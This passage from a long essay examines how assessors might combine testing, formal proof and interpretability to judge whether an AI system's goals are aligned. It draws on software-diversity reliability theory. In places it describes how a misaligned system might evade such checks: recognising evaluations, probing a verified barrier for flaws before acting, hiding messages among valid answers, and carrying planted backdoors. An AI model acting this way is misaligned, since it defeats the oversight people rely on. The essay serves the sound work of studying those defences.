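The main critics were Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, whose group had developed N-version programming, and three of his former students. Knight and Leveson quote them at length in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics said the task was too small, the testing inadequate and the programming process casual. Avizienis conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. He and a colleague also cited their own experiment, in which six programs in six languages had very few identical faults.

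Knight and Leveson replied that identical faults were the wrong thing to count. A majority vote fails when most of the programs fail on the same input, whatever the reason, and many of the joint failures in their experiment came from faults in seemingly unrelated parts of the programs. They found no evidence that the UCLA group had tested for independence. They also argued that the group's 64-page specification prescribed so much of the design that the programs had little room to differ.

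Knight and Leveson's best answer to criticism of their method is a later study led by NASA. The researchers, including one of the critics, used a process similar to UCLA's to produce 20 programs at four universities, and again found that failures were not independent. This account comes from Knight and Leveson, who were party to the dispute, but the NASA result makes it hard to blame the original finding on careless students.

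It remained unclear whether professionals would do better. Knight and Leveson doubted it, noting that a program by one participant with more than ten years' experience had faults that caused failures on the same inputs as faults in a program by a student with no experience. They had limited their original conclusion to the one task they studied, and had not said that N-version programming was useless.

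Their own figures show that it helped. The average program failed on 0.07% of inputs, but the average group of three, with majority voting, failed on only 0.004%. If the programs had failed independently, the figure would have been about 0.0001%. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, add that the groups varied a great deal, and some were considerably less reliable than some single programs. An engineer using one particular group therefore could not rely on the average benefit.

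### Why separate programmers make the same mistakes

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that programs can fail together even if the programmers work in complete isolation. Their explanation is that some inputs are harder than others for every programmer.

For each input *x*, let θ(*x*) be the proportion of all the programs that people might write for the task that would fail on *x*. If two programmers work independently, the chance that both their programs fail on that input is θ(*x*)². The chance that both fail on a randomly chosen input is the average of this quantity over all inputs:

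average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term on the right is what an engineer would expect if the programs failed independently. The second term is never negative, and it is zero only if every input that can arise is equally hard. The more the difficulty varies, the more often the programs fail together.

Littlewood and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which programs face only five kinds of demand. One kind makes up 99% of all demands and never causes a failure. The other four make up the remaining 1%, and each causes between 10% and 70% of programs to fail. A randomly chosen program fails on 0.58% of demands. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on about 0.003% of demands, but they actually both fail on 0.37%, more than a hundred times as many. When one program fails, the demand is probably a hard one, so the other has a 64% chance of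 failing too.

An engineer cannot easily correct for this, because estimating θ for a single input would require many independently written programs, which nobody commissions for a real project. The result is also an average over pairs of programs, so a particular pair may do better or worse.

### Choosing methods with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee's model covers programmers who are free to work as they like. Littlewood and Miller extended it in 1989, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, to managers who deliberately make teams use different methods, such as different programming languages or testing regimes. Each method then has its own pattern of difficulty. If one team uses method A and the other uses method B, the chance that both programs fail on a random input is:

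(average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. It is zero if an input's difficulty for one method has no linear relation to its difficulty for the other.

Suppose half of all inputs depend on geometry and half on timing. Programs written by method A fail on 1.9% of the geometry inputs and 0.1% of the timing inputs, and these rates are reversed for method B. Every program therefore fails on 1% of inputs overall, so if failures were independent, any two programs would fail together on one input in 10,000. Two programs written by method A fail together on about 1.8 inputs in 10,000. One program from each method fail together on only about 0.2 in 10,000, which is fewer than if their failures were independent.

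Airbus used *forced diversity* of this kind for the flight control software of the A320. But a manager who wants a negative covariance has to know where each method is weak. Without that knowledge, there is no reason to expect better than a small positive covariance, though according to *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, the worst case is then Eckhardt and Lee's result.

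### From programs to arguments

In a multi-legged argument about an AI system's goals, each leg corresponds to a program, each misaligned system to an input, and each false pass to a program failure. If some misaligned systems are harder to detect than others, whichever leg the assessor uses, false passes will coincide for the reason Eckhardt and Lee gave.

The following figures are hypothetical and do not come from any study. Suppose that 80% of misaligned systems are easy to detect, and each leg misses 1% of them. The other 20% are hard, and each leg misses 46% of those. Each leg then misses 10% of misaligned systems overall. Within each group the legs fail independently, so three legs together miss 0.0001% of the easy systems and about 9.7% of the hard ones. Over all misaligned systems, the results are:

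| Number of legs | Missed by all, if each misses 10% independently | Missed by all, with easy and hard systems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 4.2% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.9% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.9% |

An assessor who multiplied the overall miss rates would expect three legs together to miss one misaligned system in a thousand, but they actually miss about one in fifty. Almost all of those are hard systems, so improving the legs on easy systems would barely change the combined miss rate. Each leg after the second only slightly more than halves the risk, because the systems still undetected are almost all hard ones, and each leg misses nearly half of those.

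In their network, Littlewood and Wright assume that verification and testing give independent results for a system with a known probability of failure on demand (pfd) and a correct specification. They warn that this does not imply the results are independent across all systems with a pfd above 10⁻³, the systems for which the claim is false. Some of those systems fail far more often than others, and both verification and testing are more likely to catch the ones that do.

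Littlewood and Miller's extension suggests looking for a third leg that is good at catching the hard systems. If the new leg missed 10% of both easy and hard misaligned systems, the three legs would all miss about 0.4%, compared with 1.9%. If it caught every hard system and missed 12.5% of the easy ones, they would all miss only 0.001%. These three versions of the third leg have the same overall miss rate, so that rate would not help an assessor choose between them.

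Bloomfield and Littlewood think forced diversity may have more scope in arguments than in programs, since people may understand an argument's weaknesses better than a design's. They expect that choosing legs with different assumptions will probably mean assuming less in each, so each will need more evidence to reach the same confidence. The benefit may also be modest. In their example with two testing legs, halving the chance that both sets of assumptions are false, compared with independence, raises confidence only from 89.1% to 89.55%, because most of the remaining doubt comes from the limited amount of testing. For AI systems, it is an open question whether assessors understand each leg's weaknesses well enough to choose legs this way. It is also unclear whether a single cause, such as a system's ability to recognise when it is being examined, could undermine every leg.

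### Physicists who were too sure

Henrion and Fischhoff's *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants* (1986) studies the overconfident physicists whom Bloomfield and Littlewood recall. According to figures from the study on the blog Overcoming Bias, 7% of 306 estimates of particle properties fell outside a 98% confidence interval, where only 2% should have. In seven smaller sets of estimates, the share ranged from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%. *Not Normal* (2016), a much larger analysis of about 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities, also finds extreme disagreements far more often than the stated uncertainties imply.

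Each laboratory could have underestimated its own errors separately, so this does not show that they made the same mistakes. Physicists could also check their old measurements against better ones made later, whereas there is no agreed measurement of an AI system's goals to check against.

### Collecting evidence of independence

The most direct evidence would come from an experiment like Knight and Leveson's. Researchers would need a mix of systems they knew were misaligned and systems they had good reason to think were aligned. Different examiners would apply each leg to every system without knowing which systems were misaligned. The researchers would then count how often the same misaligned system passed more than one leg, and compare this with the rate expected from the individual miss rates if the legs failed independently.

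A convincing result would require many misaligned systems. In the hypothetical population above, about two in every 100 misaligned systems would pass all three legs, but a sample of 100 would have a 14% chance of containing none of them. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below one in a thousand, researchers would need to test about 3,000 misaligned systems and find that none passed all three. Knight and Leveson could generate a million inputs with a program, but few misaligned systems are known.

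Researchers can make more misaligned systems by deliberately training them to have bad goals, but these systems may be unusually easy to detect. If they all came from the easy group, each leg would miss about 1% of them, and the legs would wrongly pass the same system no more often than chance predicts. The experiment would correctly find that the legs were independent for that sample, but an assessor would be wrong to apply the finding to misaligned systems in general. The dependence comes from the difference between easy and hard systems, and the sample contained no hard ones.

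Aircraft software poses a similar problem. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates such software needs. They also think the subjective arguments for independence are too weak for engineers to treat it as an axiom.

Researchers could learn something from fewer systems by recording how close each leg came to a false pass. If two legs only just reject the same systems, those systems are probably hard for both legs to judge correctly. Assessors can also look for shared causes of failure directly. Knight and Leveson point out that hardware designers analyse how components could fail together and change their designs accordingly, and suggest that software may need an equivalent. For a multi-legged argument, assessors would list the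 conditions under which each leg would pass a misaligned system and look for conditions that appear on more than one list. Finding one would be good evidence that the legs are dependent, but finding none would be weaker evidence that they are independent, because the same people might have overlooked the same condition on every list.

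## What mathematical proof can show about an AI system's goals

A mathematical proof can mislead an assessor in fewer ways than a set of tests or an examination of a network's internals, so its possible failures are the easiest to list. A proof shows that a formal description of a system has a formally stated property. If a computer has checked every step, the conclusion is certain as long as the checking program is sound. The conclusion applies to the real system only if the description matches that system, and it helps the assessor only if the property is the one they care about.

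A proof can leave out many causes of failure, as it did for the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. According to Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, engineers used a verification tool to guarantee that bugs would not make the onboard programs fail. The guarantee did not cover a defective transistor or the physics of the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about a fifth of the risk to software.

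### World model, specification and verifier

The best-known plan for applying proof to advanced AI comes from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They want developers to give AI systems quantitative safety guarantees, as the makers of aircraft and nuclear plants already must. Their approach has three components, which developers could build with more or less rigour:

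| Component | Purpose | A weak version | A strong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Predicts how the system's outputs would affect its surroundings | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A formally verified simplification of the laws of physics |
| Safety specification | States which effects are acceptable | The impressions of a pool of human judges | A complete formal account of what people want in every context |
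| Verifier | Establishes how far the system meets the specification in the model | Ad hoc tests | A sound limit on the probability of failure, with a proof that people can read |

Without a world model, a proof can only relate a system's inputs to its outputs. For example, whether a treatment recommended by a medical system harms the patient depends on the patient's body, so a theorem about harm has to describe that body.

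The guarantee is then only as reliable as the description, but an assessor can allow for error in it. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a description that is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If a proof shows that the system stays safe for *n* steps under that description, it will stay safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a thousand steps, this lower bound is only about 37%.

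Dickson says that advocates mostly hope to guarantee failure rates of zero. Dalrymple and colleagues' looser definition also accepts a proved upper limit on the probability of failure, or an estimate that would converge on such a limit given enough computing time. These weaker guarantees are easier to obtain, but an estimate that has not yet converged may miss a rare failure, just as a test can.

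### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Dickson's main objection is that the most serious threats from AI involve human bodies, minds and societies, which nobody can model precisely. He argues that predicting how a new virus would affect someone would require simulating the virus and the whole body for years. In 2022 researchers simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes, and the body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. A simulation would also need accurate starting data. Scientists at Google spent years mapping one millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes.

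*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach, replies that a model can be sound without being precise. For example, it may predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, and that may be all a safety proof needs. To show that a virus can't infect people, researchers could check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells and show that no pair lets the virus in. This test would err on the side of safety, since it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

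This answers the demand for a complete simulation, but it does not cover every route to harm. Dickson also mentions inserting a dangerous sequence directly into a cell's DNA, which a check on how viruses enter cells would not detect. The check would also be hard to build. Zac Hatfield-Dodds says in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that proposals for modelling biology in this way are far beyond the state of the art.

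People are harder still to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a world model could allow for a set of possible human behaviours, and that the verifier could check the system against each. But a set wide enough to be safe will include people doing something terrible after reading almost any message, so hardly any message will pass, and someone has to justify any behaviours left out of a narrower one. In the comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, one critic asks how anyone would build a sound model of human psychology, or specify that an AI system must not exploit it. The post itself concedes that the approach is not promising for chatbots.

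The proponents also argue that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is true, but proofs and tests depend on different assumptions. A real-world test doesn't depend on anyone's model of physics, although it does depend on the test situations resembling later ones. This difference is useful to an assessor who wants to combine proof with testing, and it disappears if the testers use a simulator built from the same world model as the proof.

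### Why goals resist specification

Even with a perfect model of the world, the verifier would need a specification. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on many facts about the person and the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. The rule could instead forbid advice that the chatbot *believes* is harmful, but then the verifier would need a reliable way to read beliefs from the network.

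Engineers could replace harm in the specification with something easier to measure that usually occurs with it. The substitute may stop working once a capable system optimises against it, because the system can find situations where the two no longer occur together. Engineers could also try to learn the specification from data about people's choices, but most kinds of data, even in unlimited amounts, are compatible with many different sets of preferences.

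A specification of acceptable goals would also have to define, in terms of a network's weights and computations, what it means for the network to have a goal. Interpretability research has not supplied such a definition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of that research, finds that the field's methods help with verification and control but do not directly address what an aligned system should do. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) says the field still lacks a general logic for deriving formal claims about mechanisms from interpretability results.

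Proponents of guaranteed safe AI reply that most other approaches also face this problem, because they too need a formal statement of what the system should optimise. They add that AI systems could help by finding cases where two proposed specifications conflict. They also argue that engineers can sometimes specify the behaviour of a whole machine when they cannot specify its parts. For example, nobody can formally define what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly, but it is much easier to define "the car does not hit anything".

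The most convincing reply from proponents of Guaranteed Safe AI is that they do not need to specify goals. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes the approach as a way to contain a powerful system and still get useful work from it. Proponents want to prove that the system's outputs cannot move the world into a forbidden state, whatever its goals may be. They are not trying to guide or alter its goals, intentions or thoughts.

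A successful proof of containment would give developers a good reason to use some dangerous systems, but it would not show that those systems are aligned. A misaligned system could satisfy the same theorem as an aligned one, so the proof should leave an assessor's confidence in the system's goals roughly unchanged.

### A proof about a small transformer

Researchers can prove things about trained networks if the task is simple enough. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked with very small transformers, the type of network behind large language models. Each network receives four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and must output the largest. It has about 8,300 adjustable parameters and a single attention layer, which sets how much weight each number gets. Gross and colleagues trained 151 such networks from different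 random starting points. On average, the networks gave the right answer for 99.92% of all possible inputs.

The researchers first worked out how one network did it. The network gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number that is smaller by one, then copies whatever it attends to most into its output. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Measurements on the other 150 networks fitted the same description.

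Their proofs have two parts. One is a program that takes a network's weights and calculates a score. The other is a mathematical argument that, for any network with this architecture, the score is never higher than the true accuracy. Running the program on a particular network therefore gives a guaranteed minimum for that network. The researchers wrote 102 versions of the program, which fall into three groups:

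- *Brute force* runs the network on all 16.8 million possible inputs. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network.
- The *cubic* proof uses the network's structure to show that it needs to check only inputs with at most three different numbers. If the network handles the relevant ones correctly, it must also handle the inputs with four different numbers. The proof assumes the least favourable order in each case.
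- *Subcubic* proofs do not even go through every combination of three numbers. They treat all sufficiently small numbers together, because the network should pay them little attention, and some of them replace parts of the network with simpler approximations. Wherever they leave a detail out, they assume that it does as much damage as possible.

These are some of the results, averaged over the 151 networks:

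| Proof | Approximate number of arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Subcubic | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Subcubic, without one technique for combining worst cases | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Subcubic, with a crude limit on the error of one approximation | 2 million | 0.0003% |

All five figures are correct statements about the same networks. The last is useless, because random guessing would be right more than 1% of the time.

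The technique missing from the fourth row shows how a quick proof can lose accuracy. Suppose two parts of a calculation depend on the same input number. A quick proof might find the worst case for each part separately, and so assume that the number is 5 in one part and 60 in the other, which is impossible for any real input. Gross and colleagues avoided much of this loss by splitting one part into its average, which they could keep attached to the right number, and a small remainder. They knew the remainder was small because they had studied the network.

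Brute force will not work for larger systems, because a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 words and an input of 1,000 words has about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible inputs. A proof about such a model has to be short, so it has to rely on some understanding of how the model works. According to Gross and colleagues, the main obstacle is the part of a network that looks like noise. When they simplified three matrices separately and assumed that the small errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the guarantee became trivial. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors do not build up, in which case no short proof can show that they don't.

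Average accuracy is also the wrong kind of property for a claim about goals. A guarantee of 95.3% accuracy allows the network to do anything on about 790,000 of the possible inputs. A misaligned system that behaved badly only in rare circumstances could easily satisfy such a theorem.

### Estimates for larger networks

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* suggests that researchers might reason about what typically happens instead of the worst case. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, had already proposed such arguments, which they call *heuristic arguments*. These arguments treat small errors as unrelated unless there is a known reason to think otherwise. This makes it feasible to analyse much larger networks, but the result is an estimate that new information may overturn.

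In May 2026, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues at the centre reported their progress in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They studied plain layered networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, which have about 330,000 weights. The usual way to find such a network's average output is to run it on many random inputs. Their method estimates the average without running the network. It starts with a mathematical summary of the inputs (their averages, how they vary together and how far they depart from a bell curve) and calculates how each layer changes that summary.

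This was more accurate than sampling with the same compute budget, across a very wide range of budgets and in some cases by a factor of more than 100. The advantage was larger for rare events, which are the ones that interest a safety assessor. Sampling is bad at estimating these because an event with a probability of one in a million will probably not occur in 100,000 runs.

However, these networks were untrained and had random weights. The theorems of Wu and colleagues limit the average error over many random choices of weights, not the error for a particular network. Training puts structure into the weights, and a hidden goal would be a kind of structure. A method that assumes by default that small effects are unrelated may therefore do worst on the networks that most worry an assessor. It also needs formally specified inputs and a formal measure of what counts as bad, which a developer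 could provide for a board game but not for most of what a language model does.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to grade explanations of how a network works, because a more faithful explanation should give a better guarantee. This raises the question of whether a proof derived from an explanation can count as separate evidence.

### When a proof depends on interpretability

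An assessor might reasonably doubt that a proof adds to the interpretability evidence. If researchers misunderstood a network and then based a proof on that misunderstanding, both would seem to rest on the same mistake, and their agreement would add nothing.

The work on small transformers shows that this does not have to happen. Suppose that Gross and colleagues had been wrong about one of their networks, and that it gave most attention to whichever number came first. Their program would have used worst-case values for everything its simplified picture left out, so it would have returned a low score. It could not have returned a score above the true accuracy, because the mathematical argument covers every network with that architecture, including ones that work quite differently. Some of the data also suggest that a less accurate picture leads to a lower score. Many of the subcubic proofs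 replace one matrix with a simple approximation, and among proofs of similar length, the guarantee tended to be better for networks where the approximation was closer.

Anyone can check a proof without relying on the understanding that suggested it. If that understanding is poor, researchers will probably not find a proof. They can also try a hundred strategies and keep the proof that gives the highest lower limit, because if all the limits are valid, so is the highest. Picking the best of a hundred statistical tests would be misleading, because one might succeed by luck.

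An error in the general mathematical argument could still produce a guarantee that is too high. For the small transformers, researchers would catch this by comparing the guarantee with the brute-force result, but for a large network they could compare it only with results from a sample of inputs.

The more serious risk is that the theorem relies on an interpretation that may be wrong. Suppose researchers identify a pattern of activity they believe represents an intention to deceive, then prove that it never occurs on a certain set of inputs. If they have mislabelled the pattern, even a valid proof shows nothing about deception. Any misaligned system that passes the interpretability check because of the wrong label will also pass the proof, so if 10% of misaligned systems pass the check this way, the same 10% will still pass once the proof is added.

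Nobody can yet specify goals directly, so a proof about goals would probably have to take its terms from interpretability in this way. Dalrymple and colleagues include a version of this idea among their options, in which the specification is written in logic and its basic concepts are neural networks that nobody has interpreted. An assessor should therefore ask whether the interpretation is part of the theorem's statement or was used only in the search for a proof. In the largest-number task it was used only in the search, because the largest number can be defined without studying the network.

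Proof and interpretability are also likely to be unavailable together, because researchers can find compact proofs only for networks they understand well. Proof will therefore usually add least for the systems that are hardest to interpret, where a second kind of evidence would be most valuable. A failed search for a proof does not wrongly pass a system, so it does not make anyone overconfident.

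### The probability of perfection

To combine a proof with other evidence numerically, an assessor has to express their doubt about the proof as a probability. Littlewood (2000), in *The use of proof in diversity arguments*, suggested how to do this for a complex safety system with a simple backup. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, worked out the details.

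They had Sizewell B's two protection systems in mind. Channel A is too complex for anyone to believe that it has no faults, so assessors estimate its pfd. Channel B is so simple that it might be *perfect*, meaning that it would never fail critically however long it operated. Assessors estimate the probability that it is not. If both probabilities are known, then

probability that both channels fail on a demand ≤ (pfd of A) × (probability that B is imperfect)

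Eckhardt and Lee showed that multiplying two channels' probabilities of failure on demand is unsafe when some demands are harder than others. Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by using the probability that channel B is perfect, because perfection does not vary from one demand to the next. Channel B either has a fault somewhere or does not, and knowing that it has one does not help predict whether channel A will fail on a given demand. They also make the worst-case assumption that an imperfect channel B fails whenever channel A does.

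A system with a valid proof can still be imperfect, so the probability of imperfection has to include the chance that the specification is wrong, that the proof tool is unsound or that the proof leaves out part of the channel. Evidence from operation can also change this probability. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues model how it changes as a system keeps working without failures in *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*.

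In practice, assessors don't know either probability, and their doubts about the two may be connected. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the developers understood the requirements. If they did, A's pfd is 10⁻⁴ and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect. If the developers misunderstood, A's pfd is 10⁻² and B is certainly imperfect. Multiplying the assessor's average figures for the two channels gives about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, but the correct limit is about 10⁻³, roughly eight times higher.

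Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by giving common causes a separate probability, *C*, and assuming that both channels fail whenever one is present:

probability of failure ≤ *C* + (1 − *C*) × (pfd of A) × (probability that B is imperfect)

The last two figures now apply only when there is no common cause. In an example from *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, *C* is 10⁻⁵ and the other two are 10⁻³ each, for a total of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. More than 90% of that comes from *C*, so a better proof would hardly reduce the total.

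### Multiplying doubts about arguments

Littlewood and Rushby's reasoning about layers of protection also works for legs of an argument. Let *t* be the proportion of misaligned systems that pass the tests. Call a method of proof perfect if it would never pass a misaligned system, and let *s* be the probability that it is imperfect. The expected proportion of misaligned systems that pass both legs is then at most *t* × *s*. If *t* and *s* are both 10%, the bound is 1%.

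The multiplication is justified only under certain conditions:

- Perfection has to mean what it says. The specification must exclude every dangerous goal, and the checking must be sound.
- The researchers must fix the method before they see the system. If they write a new specification for each system, using whatever they can learn about its internals, they may make their mistakes on the same hard systems that deceive the testers.
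- The assessor's doubts about the tests and about the specification must be unconnected, once *C* has absorbed any shared causes. A mistaken idea of what alignment is would be one of those causes.

For goals, the first problem is the value of *s*. Nobody has a specification that excludes every dangerous goal, so an assessor could hardly put the probability of imperfection below, say, 95%. If 10% of misaligned systems pass the tests, up to 9.5% pass both legs. The method of calculation is sound, but the assessor has too little confidence in the specification for the proof to add much. In the earlier example, adding proof to testing removed most of the doubt because the assessor was already 90% sure of the specification.

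### Narrower claims that proof can support

Proof is more useful for the programs around an AI system, because engineers can often define what those programs should do. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* mentions seL4, a fully verified microkernel, which is the innermost part of an operating system. A developer could use such software to stop an AI system from reading certain files or reaching the internet. Dalrymple and colleagues list other targets for proof, such as a machine that nobody can log into without the right credentials and AI hardware that works only in certain places or for a limited time. Engineers already prove that some controllers keep a robot from colliding with things or hold a drone within a safe region.

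An AI system can be a component of such a machine even if nobody has proved anything about its neural network. In one design, an advanced controller runs a system such as a power grid, with a simple backup controller on standby. A verified program predicts the grid's state a few steps ahead and switches control to the backup before the grid reaches a state from which the backup could not recover. This requires a good model of the grid, but no knowledge of the advanced controller's goals.

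Proof can also limit what a system communicates. If a problem has exactly one correct answer, and a checker has verified that the system's answer is correct and unique, the system can only choose whether to give it. It can't hide a message in its choice between several correct answers. The critic who asked about human psychology also asked how much economically valuable work has this form, and the share is probably small. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software in general, but he thinks developers who relied on it instead of building generally capable AI would not be competitive.

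A verified barrier looks like a good candidate for Littlewood and Rushby's channel B, but a capable AI system may break one of their assumptions. Suppose the system attempts a forbidden action on one task in a thousand, and the barrier has a 1% chance of being imperfect. Multiplying these gives an upper limit of one in 100,000 on the chance that a forbidden action succeeds on a given task. This assumes that the system is no more likely to attempt the action if the barrier has a flaw. Unlike a reactor's protection software, which does not look for faults in its backup, a misaligned AI system might search the barrier for flaws and attempt the action only after finding one. If it always found and used any flaw that existed, the limit would rise to 1%.

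Even a narrow proof covers only what its model includes. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs left out.

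## What interpretability can show about an AI system's goals

A proof about an AI system's goals would probably depend on interpretability, so an assessor needs to know how much interpretability can establish. When a language model reads a text, it converts each word or piece of a word (a *token*) into a long list of numbers, which every layer of the network then updates. The model's developer can easily record all of these numbers, called *activations*, but working out what they mean is much harder. Many researchers think that a network represents a concept as a direction, meaning a pattern across the whole list, and that it packs in more concepts than the list has numbers. This packing, called *superposition*, makes concepts overlap, so a single number rarely has a clear meaning.

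### Probes

A *probe* is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input. To build one for deception, researchers collect passages in which a model is deceptive and passages in which it is honest, and record the activations *h* for each. They then fit a list of weights *w* so that the score *w* · *h* is above a threshold for the deceptive passages and below it for the honest ones. Scoring new passages then takes very little computation.

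A favourable result would be a probe score that stays below the threshold in every situation the assessors try. The linking assumption is that a system with a dangerous goal would produce the pattern the probe learned from its examples, even in situations unlike those examples. A reader of *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, a 2025 post by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, pointed to a probe for strategic deception that was 95–99% accurate. Nanda replied that he would be shocked if probes gave more than 99% confidence on unfamiliar material in new generations of models. He nonetheless told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert" to probes.

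Even 99% accuracy may not be enough if deception is rare. Suppose that one response in 10,000 is deceptive and that a probe wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. Among a million responses, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms and catch at most 100 deceptive responses. Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms, but the probe would miss more deceptive responses.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026) mention two other limits of probes in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Each probe measures one concept that a researcher thought of in advance, and it may pick up information that the network carries but does not use.

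### Sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* does not need a list of concepts in advance. It is a second network, which researchers train to rebuild the first network's activations from a large dictionary of directions:

*h* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

Each direction *d* is a *feature*, and each number *f* measures how active that feature is. Training keeps almost all of these numbers at zero for any given token. Researchers or a language model then look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and give it a label.

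Here the result would be favourable if no feature labelled, for example, "deception" or "hidden agenda" were active when the system makes important decisions. This supports a claim about goals only if the dictionary contains a feature for the dangerous goal and the label is right. The goal must also not depend on the part of the activations that the sum of features fails to rebuild, or on a combination of features that look harmless individually.

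### Interventions

Researchers test whether a network uses a representation by changing that representation and observing the output. They can strengthen a direction in the activations (*steering*), remove it (*ablation*) or replace it with another. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, to think of a sport and then name it. They found "Soccer" represented in the activations just before the answer. When they replaced the soccer direction with the rugby direction and changed nothing else, the model answered "Rugby".

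A favourable result about a system's goals would be that it still behaves well after researchers strengthen or remove whatever might be holding bad behaviour back. Treating this as evidence about goals assumes that the researchers changed the right representation and nothing else, and that assumption can fail. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) steered models towards honesty and found that the models often confessed to misalignment they did not have.

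### Finding deception and ruling it out

It is much easier to show that a model represents deception than to show that it has no hidden goal. One well-tested example is enough to show that a model represents deception, though the representation may be harmless, since a model also has to represent deception to summarise a spy novel. To rule out a hidden goal, researchers would have to show that their search covered every form a dangerous goal could take inside the network. This need for completeness is one of Nanda's main reasons for doubt. He asks how researchers would know that they had not simply missed such a goal, and whether they would have to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model.

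It is unclear what such a percentage should measure, because a dictionary could rebuild nearly all the variation in the activations and still miss something that controls behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues split the representations of various concepts into a small part, connected with words the model might say, and a large remainder. The small part typically held 6–7% of the variation. When they swapped only that part for another concept's, the new word entered the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

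In a reply to Nanda's post, one commenter proposed running only the part of a model that researchers understand. If they understood 99.9% of it, they could leave out the other 0.1% instead of having to prove it harmless. Others doubted this would work. One said that existing explanations account for at most 20–50% of even the tiny parts of a model they address. Another thought that a model rebuilt from features could still behave in unwanted ways, because the features' labels might not be quite accurate.

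An incomplete search can still be useful. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden goal, and a search would find half of all such goals without raising false alarms. A clean result lowers that probability to about 5.3%. If the search would find 95% of them, the probability falls to about 0.6%. The assessor therefore needs to know the detection rate, which researchers have tried to measure by hiding goals in models.

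### Anthropic's sketch of 2024

In 2024 Anthropic published three sketches of safety arguments for future models that might be able to cause a catastrophe and to sabotage their own evaluations. They were hypothetical examples, not policy, and Anthropic did not think that any of them fully succeeded. One relied on interpretability:

1. The developers train sparse autoencoders on every layer of the model. They pick out features related to deception, secret agendas and harmful plans, with help from a weaker model that they have less reason to distrust.
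2. They monitor these features while people use the model. The most worrying ones, such as an intention to carry out a harmful plan, end the session.
3. They steer features related to truth, so that the model treats as true a statement that it is in a test, or that nobody is watching. They then compare its behaviour in the two conditions.
4. They never use the features in training, which might teach the model to avoid activating them.

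To validate the method, the developers would apply it to three deliberately misaligned models. Some of the worrying features would have to be active every time one of these models misbehaved, and switching them off would have to prevent the misbehaviour. A separate team would also try to build a misaligned model that could get past the whole procedure.

The sketch includes an argument for completeness. Researchers would measure how many training examples it takes to plant a *backdoor* (bad behaviour that appears only in a specific context) and how often something must occur in the data for an autoencoder to learn a feature for it. They could then train the autoencoder on enough data to learn the features involved in any backdoor. Planting a backdoor on purpose should take fewer examples than it takes for misalignment to arise by accident, so an autoencoder that learns the features for backdoors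 should also learn those for accidental misalignment.

Anthropic warned that the experiments might need an impractical number of examples or features. The argument counts examples in pretraining data, the large body of text a model learns from before developers shape its behaviour. It also doesn't obviously cover a goal that arose later, when developers reward the model for completing tasks.

Anthropic listed other weaknesses. A feature for harmful intentions will also be active when the model writes about Voldemort. Representations might change over a long conversation, so that the features no longer detect what they used to. Steering might produce activations so unusual that the model detects that something is wrong.

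### The auditing game

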